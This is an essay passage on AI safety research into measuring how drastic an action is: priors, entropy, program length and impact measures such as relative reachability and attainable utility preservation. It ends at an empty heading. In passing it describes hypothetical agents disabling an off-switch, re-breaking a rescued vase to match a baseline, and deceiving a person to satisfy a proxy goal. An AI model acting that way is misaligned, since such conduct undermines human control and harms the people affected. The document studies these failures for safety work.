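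For descriptions with finitely many states, they show how to build such a procedure. The designer first chooses a set of priors for each description. When the agent learns a constraint, it replaces each prior μ by the distribution μ′ that satisfies the constraint and has the smallest relative entropy,

Σ μ′(x) log(μ′(x)/μ(x)),

which measures how far μ′ has moved from μ. If the constraint is that some event is certain, this is the same as ordinary conditioning. Updating in this way preserves agreement between descriptions. The procedure is invariant under a given faithful map exactly when the priors in the two descriptions agree under that map before the agent learns anything.

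Suppose one heating program has only the feature "emergency", with a prior probability of 0.1. Another distinguishes a fire (0.05), a flood (0.03) and a gas leak (0.02), and treats them as mutually exclusive, so its prior probability of an emergency is also 0.1. If both programs are then given a new probability of 0.4 for an emergency, the second multiplies its three probabilities by four, to 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.4. The programs still agree, but they agreed at the start because a designer had set the probability of an emergency at 0.1.

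The set of priors becomes less informative as it is required to be invariant under a wider class of redescriptions. To be invariant under all faithful maps, it has to contain every prior that gives no possible event a probability of 0 or 1, and the procedure is then essentially entailment again. Some critics of the principle of indifference recommend something similar, an imprecise probability that can range over the whole interval from 0 to 1. An agent that planned for the worst of these priors would have no reason to treat one possible state as less likely than another.

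Halpern and Koller mention a less drastic compromise by the statistician Peter Walley, which applies to events that recur and also uses a set of priors. If k of n observations fell in some category, the probability that the next one will is between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s), where a larger s makes the agent learn more slowly. With s = 2, a kind of day that hasn't occurred in 98 days has a probability of at most 2%. The number of categories doesn't appear in the formula, so splitting the other categories more finely doesn't change these limits. But all categories that have never occurred get the same limits, so an agent couldn't use them to tell a mildly unusual day from a catastrophic one.

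Maximum entropy corresponds to a single uniform prior. The probabilities it gives the original states do not change when each state is split into the same number of new ones. For example, recording the window at all three fan speeds would have left the probability of speed 1 unchanged.

Halpern and Koller also construct a procedure that assumes independence by default. It starts with the set of all priors that treat the components of the description as independent, and it is invariant under any change that redescribes each component separately or reorders them. If the heating program's components are temperature and boiler, the designer can divide temperatures more finely without affecting the program's conclusions. The invariance doesn't cover replacing temperature with "snug", because whether the house is snug depends on both the temperature and the boiler. The designer has thus excluded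 the word that led the program to 35 degrees, which logic alone couldn't do. However, the set contains so many priors that the program still can't conclude that any possible state is improbable until it learns more.

To use this approach for an AI system's states, a designer would have to specify which components stay separate and which redescriptions leave a state's meaning unchanged. In the ventilation example, if the designer accepts residence time as an equally good description and wants the same prior for both variables, a rate above 4 must be as probable as a rate below 0.25. This rules out a uniform prior on either variable but allows many others, including some that make both events rare and some that make both common.

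The task is much harder for a large neural network. We can reject the change from "red" to "sparrow" because we know what both words mean. The network's features are long lists of numbers, and when someone replaces them with an equivalent list, there may be no way to tell whether to reject the change. The designer would also have to decide in advance how finely to divide states that nobody has seen, such as whether to count all the ways a house could burn down as one state or as thousands. That requires judging which differences matter to people, a judgment the neutral prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

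## Physical volume and program length as universal measures

Physical volume and program length seem to avoid judgements about which differences between states matter. Physics assigns a volume to every set of physical states, and the theory of computation assigns every state a program length, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. If drastic states had unusual volumes or program lengths, an agent could recognise them without a list of important features.

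### Volume in phase space

The exact state of a gas consists of three position and three momentum coordinates for each molecule. For a gas of n molecules, the possible states form a space of 6n dimensions, called its phase space. The Liouville measure of a set of states is its ordinary volume in these coordinates.

This volume stays the same under the kind of redescription that changed the densities in the ventilation example, where switching from rate to residence time shrank intervals near a rate of 5 by a factor of 25. If we describe a particle on a line by 1/q instead of its position q, intervals of position near q = 5 shrink by the same factor. But the momentum paired with the new coordinate is −q²p, where p is the old momentum, so intervals of momentum stretch by a factor of 25 and the volume doesn't change. Every canonical change of coordinates, meaning one that keeps the standard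 form of the equations of motion, preserves this volume.

Some changes of variables don't preserve relative volumes. Momenta from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 cover equal ranges, but a particle's kinetic energy is proportional to p², so in terms of energy the second range is three times as wide as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains that, by Liouville's theorem, a set of states may change shape as the system evolves but keeps its volume, measured in position and momentum. If we used energy in place of momentum, the volume would change whenever the particle sped up. The laws of motion therefore give physicists a good reason to use momentum, which the principle of indifference could not.

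### Typical states

Because phase space has infinite volume, physicists usually consider only the states with a given energy and scale their total volume to 1. *Probability as typicality* counts the states in a set as typical if the set's volume is close to 1. If a box contains 100 molecules of a thin gas, the states with every molecule in the left half make up 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With as many molecules as there are in a room, the fraction is far smaller.

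Ludwig Boltzmann's version of the theory groups exact states, or microstates, into macrostates that share large-scale properties such as pressure. The entropy of a macrostate M is

S(M) = k log μ(M),

where μ(M) is its volume and k is Boltzmann's constant. Equilibrium is the macrostate with the largest volume. For gases it covers nearly all the states at a given energy, as *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) notes. This isn't true of every system. In some, the Stanford Encyclopedia's authors point out, the other macrostates together are larger than equilibrium.

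*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) argues that the exact choice of measure hardly matters, because all measures that are absolutely continuous with respect to the Liouville measure agree on which behaviour is typical. A measure is absolutely continuous in this sense if it assigns zero to every set with zero Liouville volume. This guarantees agreement only about sets whose volume is exactly 0 or 1. The states with all 100 molecules on the left have a tiny positive volume, so an absolutely continuous measure could still put all its weight on them. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) therefore also requires the measure to be "non-contrived". That requirement is reasonable, but it brings back the difficulty of explaining why "grue" is more contrived than "green".

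### A living planet has a small volume

Life occupies a very small part of phase space. In *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, Bunn (2009) estimates how small this part is for the proteins of a single bacterium. The bacterium has about 4 million protein molecules, each a chain of around 300 amino acids. Fixing one amino acid in place in a chain reduces the number of available microstates by a factor of at least 10. Assembling one protein therefore reduces the number by a factor of about 10²⁹⁹, and assembling all the bacterium's proteins reduces it by a factor of about 10 to the power of a billion.

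Bunn also compares the Earth with a "Dead-Earth", where all the atoms in living things have been moved to the atmosphere as simple molecules. The dead planet has higher entropy, and so a larger volume. An agent that treated small-volume states as extreme would therefore count the living planet as more extreme than the dead one, and a planet at a uniform temperature with nothing happening on it as less extreme than either.

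Reversing the rule, so that the agent avoids large increases in volume, doesn't help much. Bunn deliberately overestimates the entropy difference between the two planets and still gets only about 10⁴⁴k. Absorbed sunlight produces about 3 × 10³⁷k of entropy every second, so by this measure the death of everything on Earth is a smaller change than a year of sunlight.

The same happens in the family's house. Suppose the boiler releases 54 gigajoules of heat in a winter, and a fire would burn five tonnes of timber and release 80 gigajoules. The heat ends up in the surroundings either way, so the entropy produced is roughly proportional to the heat released. The fire therefore counts as about a winter and a half of normal heating. The Liouville measure works well for predicting which way heat flows, but that has little to do with how much a change matters to people.

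### Entropy depends on the chosen variables

Phase-space volume is also zero for every exact state, because an exact state is a single point. To call one state more typical than another by this measure, we have to put each in a group of states and compare the groups' volumes.

Edwin Jaynes thought that the grouping was partly our choice. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), he considers a crystal of Rochelle salt. A physicist may describe it by its temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and by its temperature, strain and electric polarisation in another. Each set of variables defines its own entropy function, so Jaynes regards it as meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before choosing the variables.

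*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) illustrates this with an imaginary discovery. Suppose argon comes in two kinds that are identical except that only the second dissolves in "Whifnium", a rare element nobody has found yet. One kind fills the left half of a container and the other fills the right, and they mix when we remove the partition. A physicist today would say that the entropy has stayed the same, while one who knew about Whifnium would say that it had risen by nR log 2, where n is the amount of gas in moles and R is the gas constant.

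For one mole of gas, the second physicist puts the unmixed state in a group 2^(6 × 10²³) times smaller than the mixed state's group, while the first physicist puts both states in the same group. The same arrangement of atoms is therefore extraordinarily atypical to the second physicist and ordinary to the first, and Jaynes insists that neither is wrong. The difference matters in practice because the second physicist can use a piston made of Whifnium to extract work from the mixing.

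One reply is that physics supplies the variables. *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) uses the theory's physical variables to divide states into macrostates. This works well near equilibrium. Goldstein and Lebowitz (2004), in *On the (Boltzmann) entropy of non-equilibrium systems*, show that Boltzmann's entropy agrees with thermodynamic entropy if each small region is in equilibrium and the macrostate records the locally conserved quantities, such as energy. Further from equilibrium, they need what they call an appropriate choice of variables. A house with people in it is far from equilibrium, and no conservation law gives a reason to record whether somebody is ill.

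Jaynes's argument also suggests that the right variables depend on what an agent can control. Being able to move the piston gives the physicist a new variable, its position. An AI system with better technology than ours could control many things we can't, so its macrostates would differ from ours and change again as its technology improved.

### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the computer U print x. U has to be universal, which means that it can run any other computer's programs if we put a suitable translator in front of them. To apply the measure to a world-state, an agent first writes the state as a string. (No program can calculate K exactly for every string, so a real agent would have to approximate it, for instance by compressing files.)

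A string of a million zeros has low complexity, perhaps 100 bits, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. Most strings have no such short program. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ n-bit strings can be compressed by more than c bits. With c = 10, that is less than 0.1%.

The complexity depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For two suitable universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that

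|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is because putting an interpreter in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, whose measures of complexity differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

This guarantees that two strings keep the same order only if their complexities differ by more than 2c. Suppose c is 1,000 bits. If two strings have complexities of 5,000 and 8,000 bits on one computer, the first has at most 6,000 on the other and the second at least 7,000, so the order stays the same. If they have 5,000 and 6,000, the order may change.

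The constant is fixed for a given pair of computers, but we can choose the computers after we have seen the strings. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a natural computer, U_nice, and a string s of a million coin flips. A second computer, U_bad, prints s if its program is 0, and runs p on U_nice if its program is 1 followed by p. U_bad is universal, and it gives s a complexity of 1. Every other string is one bit more complex on U_bad than on U_nice, so s is now simpler than a million zeros. The theorem still holds, because U_nice can simulate U_bad only if its program contains s, which makes the constant c about a million. The same trick can reverse the order of any two strings.

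*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, expected program lengths on reasonable computers to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) calculate that even if a translator between computers took up 12 gibibytes, more than any practical one they know of, the difference expressed as entropy would be less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That is negligible for a large physical system. But if an agent summarises the state of a house in a few hundred bits, even a difference as small as Kolmogorov expected could reverse most of its rankings.

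Some of these reversals matter for caution. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that "all zeros" is simpler than "ten zeros, then ones" on a natural computer, but less simple on a "gruesome" computer with different built-in operations. Likewise, if a computer had "snug" as a basic instruction, "always snug" would be a shorter description of the house than "always at 20 degrees", and the shorter description leads to 35 degrees with the new boiler.

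Predictions based on program length converge as the observed sequence gets longer, whichever universal computer we use, so the usual reply is that such differences disappear with enough data. But Neth shows that computable approximations, which are all a real agent could use, don't always converge. A cautious agent also has to judge states for which it has no data yet.

### Atypical compared with what?

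Complexity gives a precise way to say that a string looks wrong for its supposed source. If P is the source's probability distribution, the randomness deficiency of x is roughly

−log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

where K(x|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has P as an input. The first term is the number of bits we would expect to need for x if it came from P. According to *Meaningful Information*, x is typical for P if the deficiency is about zero. A large deficiency means that x has a pattern the source wouldn't normally produce.

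Suppose a source produces strings of a million bits. If the source is a fair coin, a string of a million zeros has probability 2^(−1,000,000), so the first term is 1,000,000. The second term is about 100, so the deficiency is about 999,900. If the source can emit only zeros, the same string has probability 1 and both terms are close to zero.

| String | Deficiency under a fair coin | Deficiency under a source that emits only zeros |
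|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | About 999,900 bits | About 0 |
| A typical run of a million coin flips | About 0 | Infinite |

This test is much better than density scoring in some ways. Its rate of false alarms has a known limit. For a closely related version, *Problems of robustness for universal coding schemes* (2008) states that a string drawn from P has at most a 2⁻ᵐ probability of having a deficiency of m or more, so a deficiency of 20 or more occurs less than once in a million. The test also catches states that are suspiciously probable, such as 100 heads in a row from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For that sequence, the first term is about 74 bits, so if the second is 15, the deficiency is about 59 and the test flags the sequence.

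Redescribing the states also changes the deficiency little, provided the redescription is short to state. If we rename all the strings and translate P to match, the first term stays the same and the second changes by at most about the length of a program that does the renaming. A program that swaps a million zeros with a typical run of a million coin flips would need almost a million bits. The deficiency therefore resists the contrived redescriptions that defeat density scoring, though the length of the renaming program still depends on the computer that runs it.

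But the test requires a P, and the table shows that the choice of P determines the result. Program length can't supply a useful one. The obvious candidate is the universal distribution, which gives each string a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. Then −log₂ P(x) equals K(x) up to a constant, so subtracting K(x) leaves about zero for every string, and no string would count as atypical.

### Simple worlds and dangerous ones

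An agent could use complexity alone, without P. Suppose it avoided complex states, and an AI system proposed to cover the planet with identical paperclips in a regular grid. The agent could describe the result by specifying one paperclip, the spacing and the number of copies. That description is far shorter than one of the present world, so the agent would not object.

If the agent avoided simple states instead, it would reject the paperclips, but it would also prefer a broken vase to an intact one, because recording where every fragment landed takes more bits. Looking for states about as complex as the present one would not work either. Inverting every bit in a string takes only a short program, so a string and its inverse have almost the same complexity. If each bit records whether a particular person is alive, a world where nearly everyone is alive is about as complex as one where nearly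 everyone is dead.

Ebtekar and Hutter study a measure, proposed by Péter Gács, that combines program length with physical volume. They divide phase space into small cells and define the entropy of a cell x as

K(x) + log π(x),

where π(x) is its Liouville volume. This definition requires no temperature, pressure or other macroscopic variable, so it avoids the choice that Jaynes described. It does require a universal computer and a division into cells. For their main results, the cells must also be memoryless, which means that the present cell alone determines the probabilities of future ones. When real systems have such a division, even approximately, is an open problem.

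The combined measure doesn't identify dangerous states any better. Ebtekar and Hutter note that a state with all its particles in one place has low entropy, because a short program can repeat the coordinates. The same applies to other regular arrangements, such as crystals or rows of paperclips. At the level of atoms, most of the bits describe heat, so the temperature of the paperclips could affect the result more than their having replaced everything else.

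### The search for a natural computer

Müller tried to remove complexity's dependence on the choice of computer, using the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. For example, U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad. Suppose we feed a universal computer random bits, and whenever the bits form a program for imitating another computer, we switch to that computer. If the share of time this random walk spent at each computer converged to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the computer is. We could then average complexity over all computers, using these values as weights.

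Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal computers in which the i-th computer leads to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The chance of following the chain forever is at least the product of these probabilities, about 0.29, so the walk can leave its starting point and never return.

The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of computers. But for every such set, we can permute the strings its computers print to get another set that works equally well. Müller interprets this as renaming the things the strings describe. For example, we could record the state of a gas by listing the positions first and then the velocities, or the reverse. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly shows that choosing a reference computer is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, and suggests that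 a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence must fail. The theorems cover only this kind of random walk, so they don't prove the general conclusion. The argument for it is that the renaming problem would affect any method that treats all encodings alike. Ebtekar and Hutter hope that physics will help, since a real computer with a tiny control unit has no room to store a million arbitrary bits. That would rule out U_bad, but not a computer with "snug" built in, which takes only a few extra bits.

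### Badly chosen computers

The choice of computer can harm an agent's behaviour much more than it harms predictions. AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. When a method with this weighting only predicts a computable sequence, changing the computer changes the bound on its errors by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

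In one construction, AIXI's objective covers only its first m steps, and every program begins with m bits that scramble its actions. Every action has the same consequences when averaged over all possible scramblings. AIXI is then indifferent between all courses of action, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

The other construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that any departure from the policy leads to permanent zero reward, so it expects at most about 0.09 from departing. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1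 from doing so. While the agent follows the policy, experience never corrects its belief, because both hypotheses make the same predictions.

An agent with such a prior is extremely cautious, but the choice of computer determines what it is cautious about. A heating program will avoid turning the heating up if the policy is to keep the house at 20 degrees, and will avoid turning it down just as strongly if the policy is 35.

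The computers behind such priors needn't be very strange. When ε is 0.1, the dogmatic computer needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the original one. For the original to imitate the dogmatic one, it needs a translator whose length depends mainly on the original computer and the policy, so the translator can be short if both are simple. Requiring short translators in both directions therefore wouldn't exclude a dogmatic prior for "keep it at 35 degrees". Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard computer.

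Exploration can help an agent correct a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that explored enough would sometimes break the dogmatic policy and find that nothing terrible happens. However, Leike and Hutter warn that an agent whose exploration guarantees eventual success in every computable environment has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Such an agent would have to give up the caution that the prior was supposed to provide.

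## Measuring extremeness by what agents can still achieve

Phase-space volume and program length both depend on what a state contains. Some AI safety researchers prefer to rate an action by what agents can still achieve afterwards. Breaking a vase moves very little matter, but nobody can put flowers in it anymore, and every goal that needs the vase is harder to achieve. An agent could count an action as extreme if the action greatly changes what the agent can achieve later. It wouldn't have to measure the distance between two states.

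Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure and subtract it from the reward for the agent's task. The penalty suits an agent that is unsure of its objective and expects people to correct it. If the agent can still achieve many goals when they do, the right one is probably among them.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

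R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, R is 1 when the agent can get to y at all and 0 when it can't.

Relative reachability compares the present state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

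Here d is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set S. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β·d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. It can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it has no reason to walk through a vase to save a few steps.

A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking more. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with each broken vase. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all the states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, which is half the largest possible penalty. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999.

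The choice of baseline also matters. The robot that broke the toy train was comparing the world with its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt, because some states can no longer be reached once the customer has eaten it.

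Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted solved that problem but caused another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The researchers avoided both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. But someone still has to define "doing nothing". If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling the passenger's coffee would count as harmless.

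### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which needn't include the right one. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under Rᵢ, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

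R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

Relative reachability is roughly a special case in which each state has its own auxiliary reward function, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else.

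Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushed a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out. Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. With 30 of these functions, an agent that planned ahead avoided the side effect in all five worlds, and in the crate world five functions were enough. The researchers concluded that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. An agent that has wedged a crate in a corner can achieve less under many reward functions, most likely including the right one.

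The random numbers in this measure contain no information about what people want, but the researchers had already chosen which features were important when they drew the grids. Each world had a short list of states, and no two of them differed only in a scratch on the crate or the movement of the air.

### Turner's case against world-states

Alex Turner has argued that the choice of description doesn't matter, because impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, not a property of world-states. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which first set out his proposal, denies that impact is about the identities of objects, the positions of particles or any list of variables. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves plenty of energy for other things, while turning the planet into paperclips leaves almost none. An action can have a large impact by using up resources needed for other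 goals, or by gaining power that would help with most of them.

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a later essay by Turner, supports this with thought experiments. Shuffling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to us. If you forgot what everything is made of, a $20,000 bonus would feel like just as big an event, so our sense of what is a big deal doesn't seem to depend on how we describe matter.

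Turner used a similar case against relative reachability in a 2019 forum discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Rotating a distant, inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees would put every state with the old arrangement out of reach, so relative reachability would rate it as maximally drastic, worse than ruining the Earth while keeping what we personally need to survive. Rohin Shah, another participant, thought the difference between the methods was smaller. Goals usually concern only some aspects of the world, but relative reachability can also ignore the rest if the designer defines it over a few features.

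These arguments persuasively explain why people find events important, since people judge events by their own goals. The agent doesn't know those goals, so the method has to substitute others. Turner writes in an endnote to the later essay that an ontology (a way of dividing up the world) can't be ridiculous, but that any ontology that can represent what you care about will do. This is true when the goal is known. If the family doesn't care how the pieces of a broken vase lie on the floor, describing the pieces in more detail doesn't change what the family wants, but it does change a set of randomly chosen goals.

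### The vase under four descriptions

Suppose a robot will finish in one of several end states, and an auxiliary reward function gives each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot could choose the best state it can reach. If it can reach n states, the probability that all their rewards are below x is xⁿ. The average best reward is therefore the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1).

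If the description distinguishes only an intact vase from a broken one, a robot that leaves the vase alone can still reach both states, and the best reward it can get averages 2/3. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the broken state, and the average falls to 1/2, a loss of 0.167.

Now suppose the description distinguishes eight arrangements of the shards, and the robot can push the shards from any arrangement into any other. Breaking the vase cuts the number of reachable states from nine to eight, so the loss is only 9/10 − 8/9, or 0.011.

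| What the description distinguishes | Reachable states before and after breaking the vase | Average loss of attainable reward | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact or broken | 2 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Intact, or broken in one of 8 arrangements | 9 and 8 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Intact and facing one of 8 ways, or broken | 9 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Nothing about the vase | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

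The vase and the robot's abilities are the same in every row. If walking around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.05 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the robot goes around it under the first and third descriptions and walks through it under the second and fourth. Dividing by the total attainable reward, as Turner and colleagues do, turns the losses in the first two rows into 0.25 and 0.012 but doesn't change the pattern.

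The reason is that each state on the list gets its own random reward. An outcome split into eight states has eight chances to contain the best state, so losing the single intact state seldom matters. A random prior over objectives therefore depends on how the designer divides up the states, as the principle of indifference did.

Some finer descriptions change these measures less. If the description also records whether a lamp is on, and the robot can always switch the lamp, there are four states and breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach. The relative reachability penalty is still 0.5, because the added detail splits every state into two. The average loss of attainable reward falls slightly, from 0.167 to 0.133.

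Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving the states unequal weights, because we care much more about being able to reach some states than others. Weights could correct the second row of the table. If the intact vase has a weight of 1/2 and each of the eight arrangements of shards has 1/16, the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 again. But someone has to know that the arrangements together deserve the same weight as the intact vase. The researchers proposed learning the weights from human feedback.

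### Krakovna's condition for invariance

In the same forum discussion, Victoria Krakovna worked out when an impact measure gives the same result under different descriptions. Her analysis starts with four levels of description, each of which is a function of the one before:

- A microstate is the exact configuration of the world, down to its quarks.
- An observation is what the agent's sensors record, such as the pixels of an image.
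- A state representation groups observations into macrostates.
- A featurization describes each macrostate by separate features, such as the colour and position of a vase.

The impact measure applies to macrostates, so its results can change with how observations are grouped into them. We can't reasonably require it to give the same results under every grouping, because one possible grouping puts all observations into a single macrostate. Nothing ever changes under that description, so the measure would have to be zero under every other grouping too.

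Krakovna therefore considers only representations that are consistent with the true reward. A representation is consistent if any two microstates with different true rewards are also in different macrostates. It may also make distinctions that don't matter to people. By this definition, an impact measure is representation-invariant if it has the same value under every consistent representation.

Let R* be the coarsest consistent representation, the one that makes the fewest distinctions. Suppose people care whether a room contains a vase but not what colour the vase is. R* then has one macrostate for a room with a vase and another for a room without. If the auxiliary reward functions assign rewards to these macrostates, we can translate the functions into a finer description that distinguishes green vases from blue ones. Each function gives the same reward for both colours, so the attainable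 rewards and the penalty stay the same.

The reverse doesn't work, because if we draw random rewards for the finer description, some functions will give green vases a higher reward than blue ones. Painting a vase will then count as a change in what the agent can attain, and no reward function on R* can express that difference. The same holds for the shards. If we draw one reward for "intact" and one for "broken", and give all eight arrangements the reward for "broken", the loss is 0.167 however finely we describe the pieces. It drops to 0.011 only if we draw nine separate rewards.

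Relative reachability needs a small change to be representation-invariant, because it counts individual macrostates, and splitting one macrostate into several changes the count. Krakovna proposes applying the measure to sets of macrostates, so that "a room with a vase" becomes "a room with a green vase or a blue one" in the finer description. She concludes that, with this change, both measures are representation-invariant if and only if the designer defines them over R*.

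This answers the question precisely, but a cautious agent can't easily use the answer. To find R*, it has to know which differences between states the true reward ignores. The agent doesn't know the true reward, which is why its designers wanted a measure of extremeness. The measure is independent of the description only after someone has used people's values to choose a description.

The definition also merges too many states if we take it literally. Suppose the family minds a broken vase exactly as much as a stained carpet. The two states have the same true reward, so they count as one state under R*, even though the robot can clean the carpet but can't mend the vase. A usable description would also have to separate states that lead to different futures.

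### How much people have to supply

Finding R* takes less knowledge than finding the true reward. An agent would have to know that it matters whether the vase is intact, but not which condition people prefer, because the penalty applies to losing either option. Krakovna argued in the forum discussion that an impact measure can be useful even if it depends on human values, as long as it is easier to design than a system that learns human values in general. She pointed to the vase experiments described earlier, in which a robot inferred what matters from the state Alice had left behind, without further human input.

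Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, was less hopeful. Turning on a computer that does anything important will disturb the surrounding air and eventually the weather, which will change when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. Measured in phase space, then, every useful plan changes the world greatly. Filan found it hard to see how an impact measure could work without a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. Getting that representation would probably take about as much human input as learning values directly, so designers could learn the values instead and would not need the impact measure.

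In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Filan suggested to Turner that random reward functions are useful only if the designer draws them from approximately the right space. In a world with an atmosphere, we would want side effects to be defined by temperature and pressure, not by the position of every molecule. So the probability distribution over reward functions, like a representation, determines which states count as different. If each arrangement of molecules has its own reward, all the arrangements are different for the agent, but if rewards depend only on temperature, most of them are equivalent.

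Krakovna had the same worry about air molecules, and ranked it first among her concerns. She expected random reward functions in the real world to mostly reward particular configurations of air. In the vase calculation, if a description pairs each condition of the vase with 1,000 arrangements of the air, all of which the robot can bring about, breaking the vase cuts the reachable states from 2,000 to 1,000, and the loss is 0.0005. A designer could partly correct for this by comparing every penalty with the penalty for some mild action, because the air arrangements would shrink both. But that wouldn't help with descriptions that split only some of the outcomes.

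An agent that can't perceive air molecules won't distinguish their arrangements, which helps. But Krakovna noted that people can't see some poisonous gases either, so we wouldn't want to limit the agent to human senses.

Turner replied that the version proposed for the real world doesn't assign rewards to states. Its utility functions apply to the agent's history of actions and observations, so the agent needs only a model that predicts its observations. In one of Turner's examples, the auxiliary goals are random weighted sums of the pixels in a camera image. Painting a wall yellow hardly changes how well the agent can achieve these goals, even one that penalises yellow, because the agent can point the camera elsewhere. Turner also asked about using survival as the only auxiliary goal, and Krakovna agreed that her worry didn't apply to that goal because it isn't random.

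These replies deal with the air molecules only by choosing a different description. A camera can't detect an odourless gas, so pixel goals would miss a leak. A measure based on a survival goal detects the loss of an off-switch but not of a vase.

On AXRP, Turner suggested drawing the auxiliary goals in the same format as the agent's main reward, so that if the main reward concerns objects, the auxiliary goals do too. Filan took this to mean that human values enter the method through the choice of variables, and Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as a robot that shouldn't break things. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the main reward's format can express what its designer forgot. The farm's system that maximised water for crops had a reward with a single variable, so no goal in that format could include the pond.

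One reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* raised another difficulty with using people's own goals. People care about things in their model of the world, and some people's models contain ghosts. An agent that tries to preserve how happy such a person expects the ghosts to be can succeed by deceiving that person, while an agent that tries to preserve how happy the ghosts can really be has nothing to measure. Another reader argued that an agent without a detailed understanding of human values would either do nothing or make many mistakes. A third answered that small errors in the auxiliary goals are probably much less dangerous than small errors in the goal the agent maximises. This is plausible for errors about how much a state is worth, but less plausible for errors about which states exist, since the penalty for the vase differed by a factor of 15 between the first two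 descriptions.

Shah's objection is more general. He thinks it is hard for any impact measure to have three properties at once: objectivity (it doesn't depend on human values), safety (it prevents every catastrophe), and usefulness (the agent can still do worthwhile things). A measure that ignores values can't distinguish a useful large change from a harmful one, so it has to prevent both or allow both. Turner called it premature to conclude that no measure could do better, since one person had worked on the proposal for only two months. Shah answered that his argument was about all possible impact measures, not only Turner's. Shah hasn't proved that the three properties are incompatible, but Krakovna's condition supports him because it achieves invariance by giving up some objectivity.

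### What "most objectives" means

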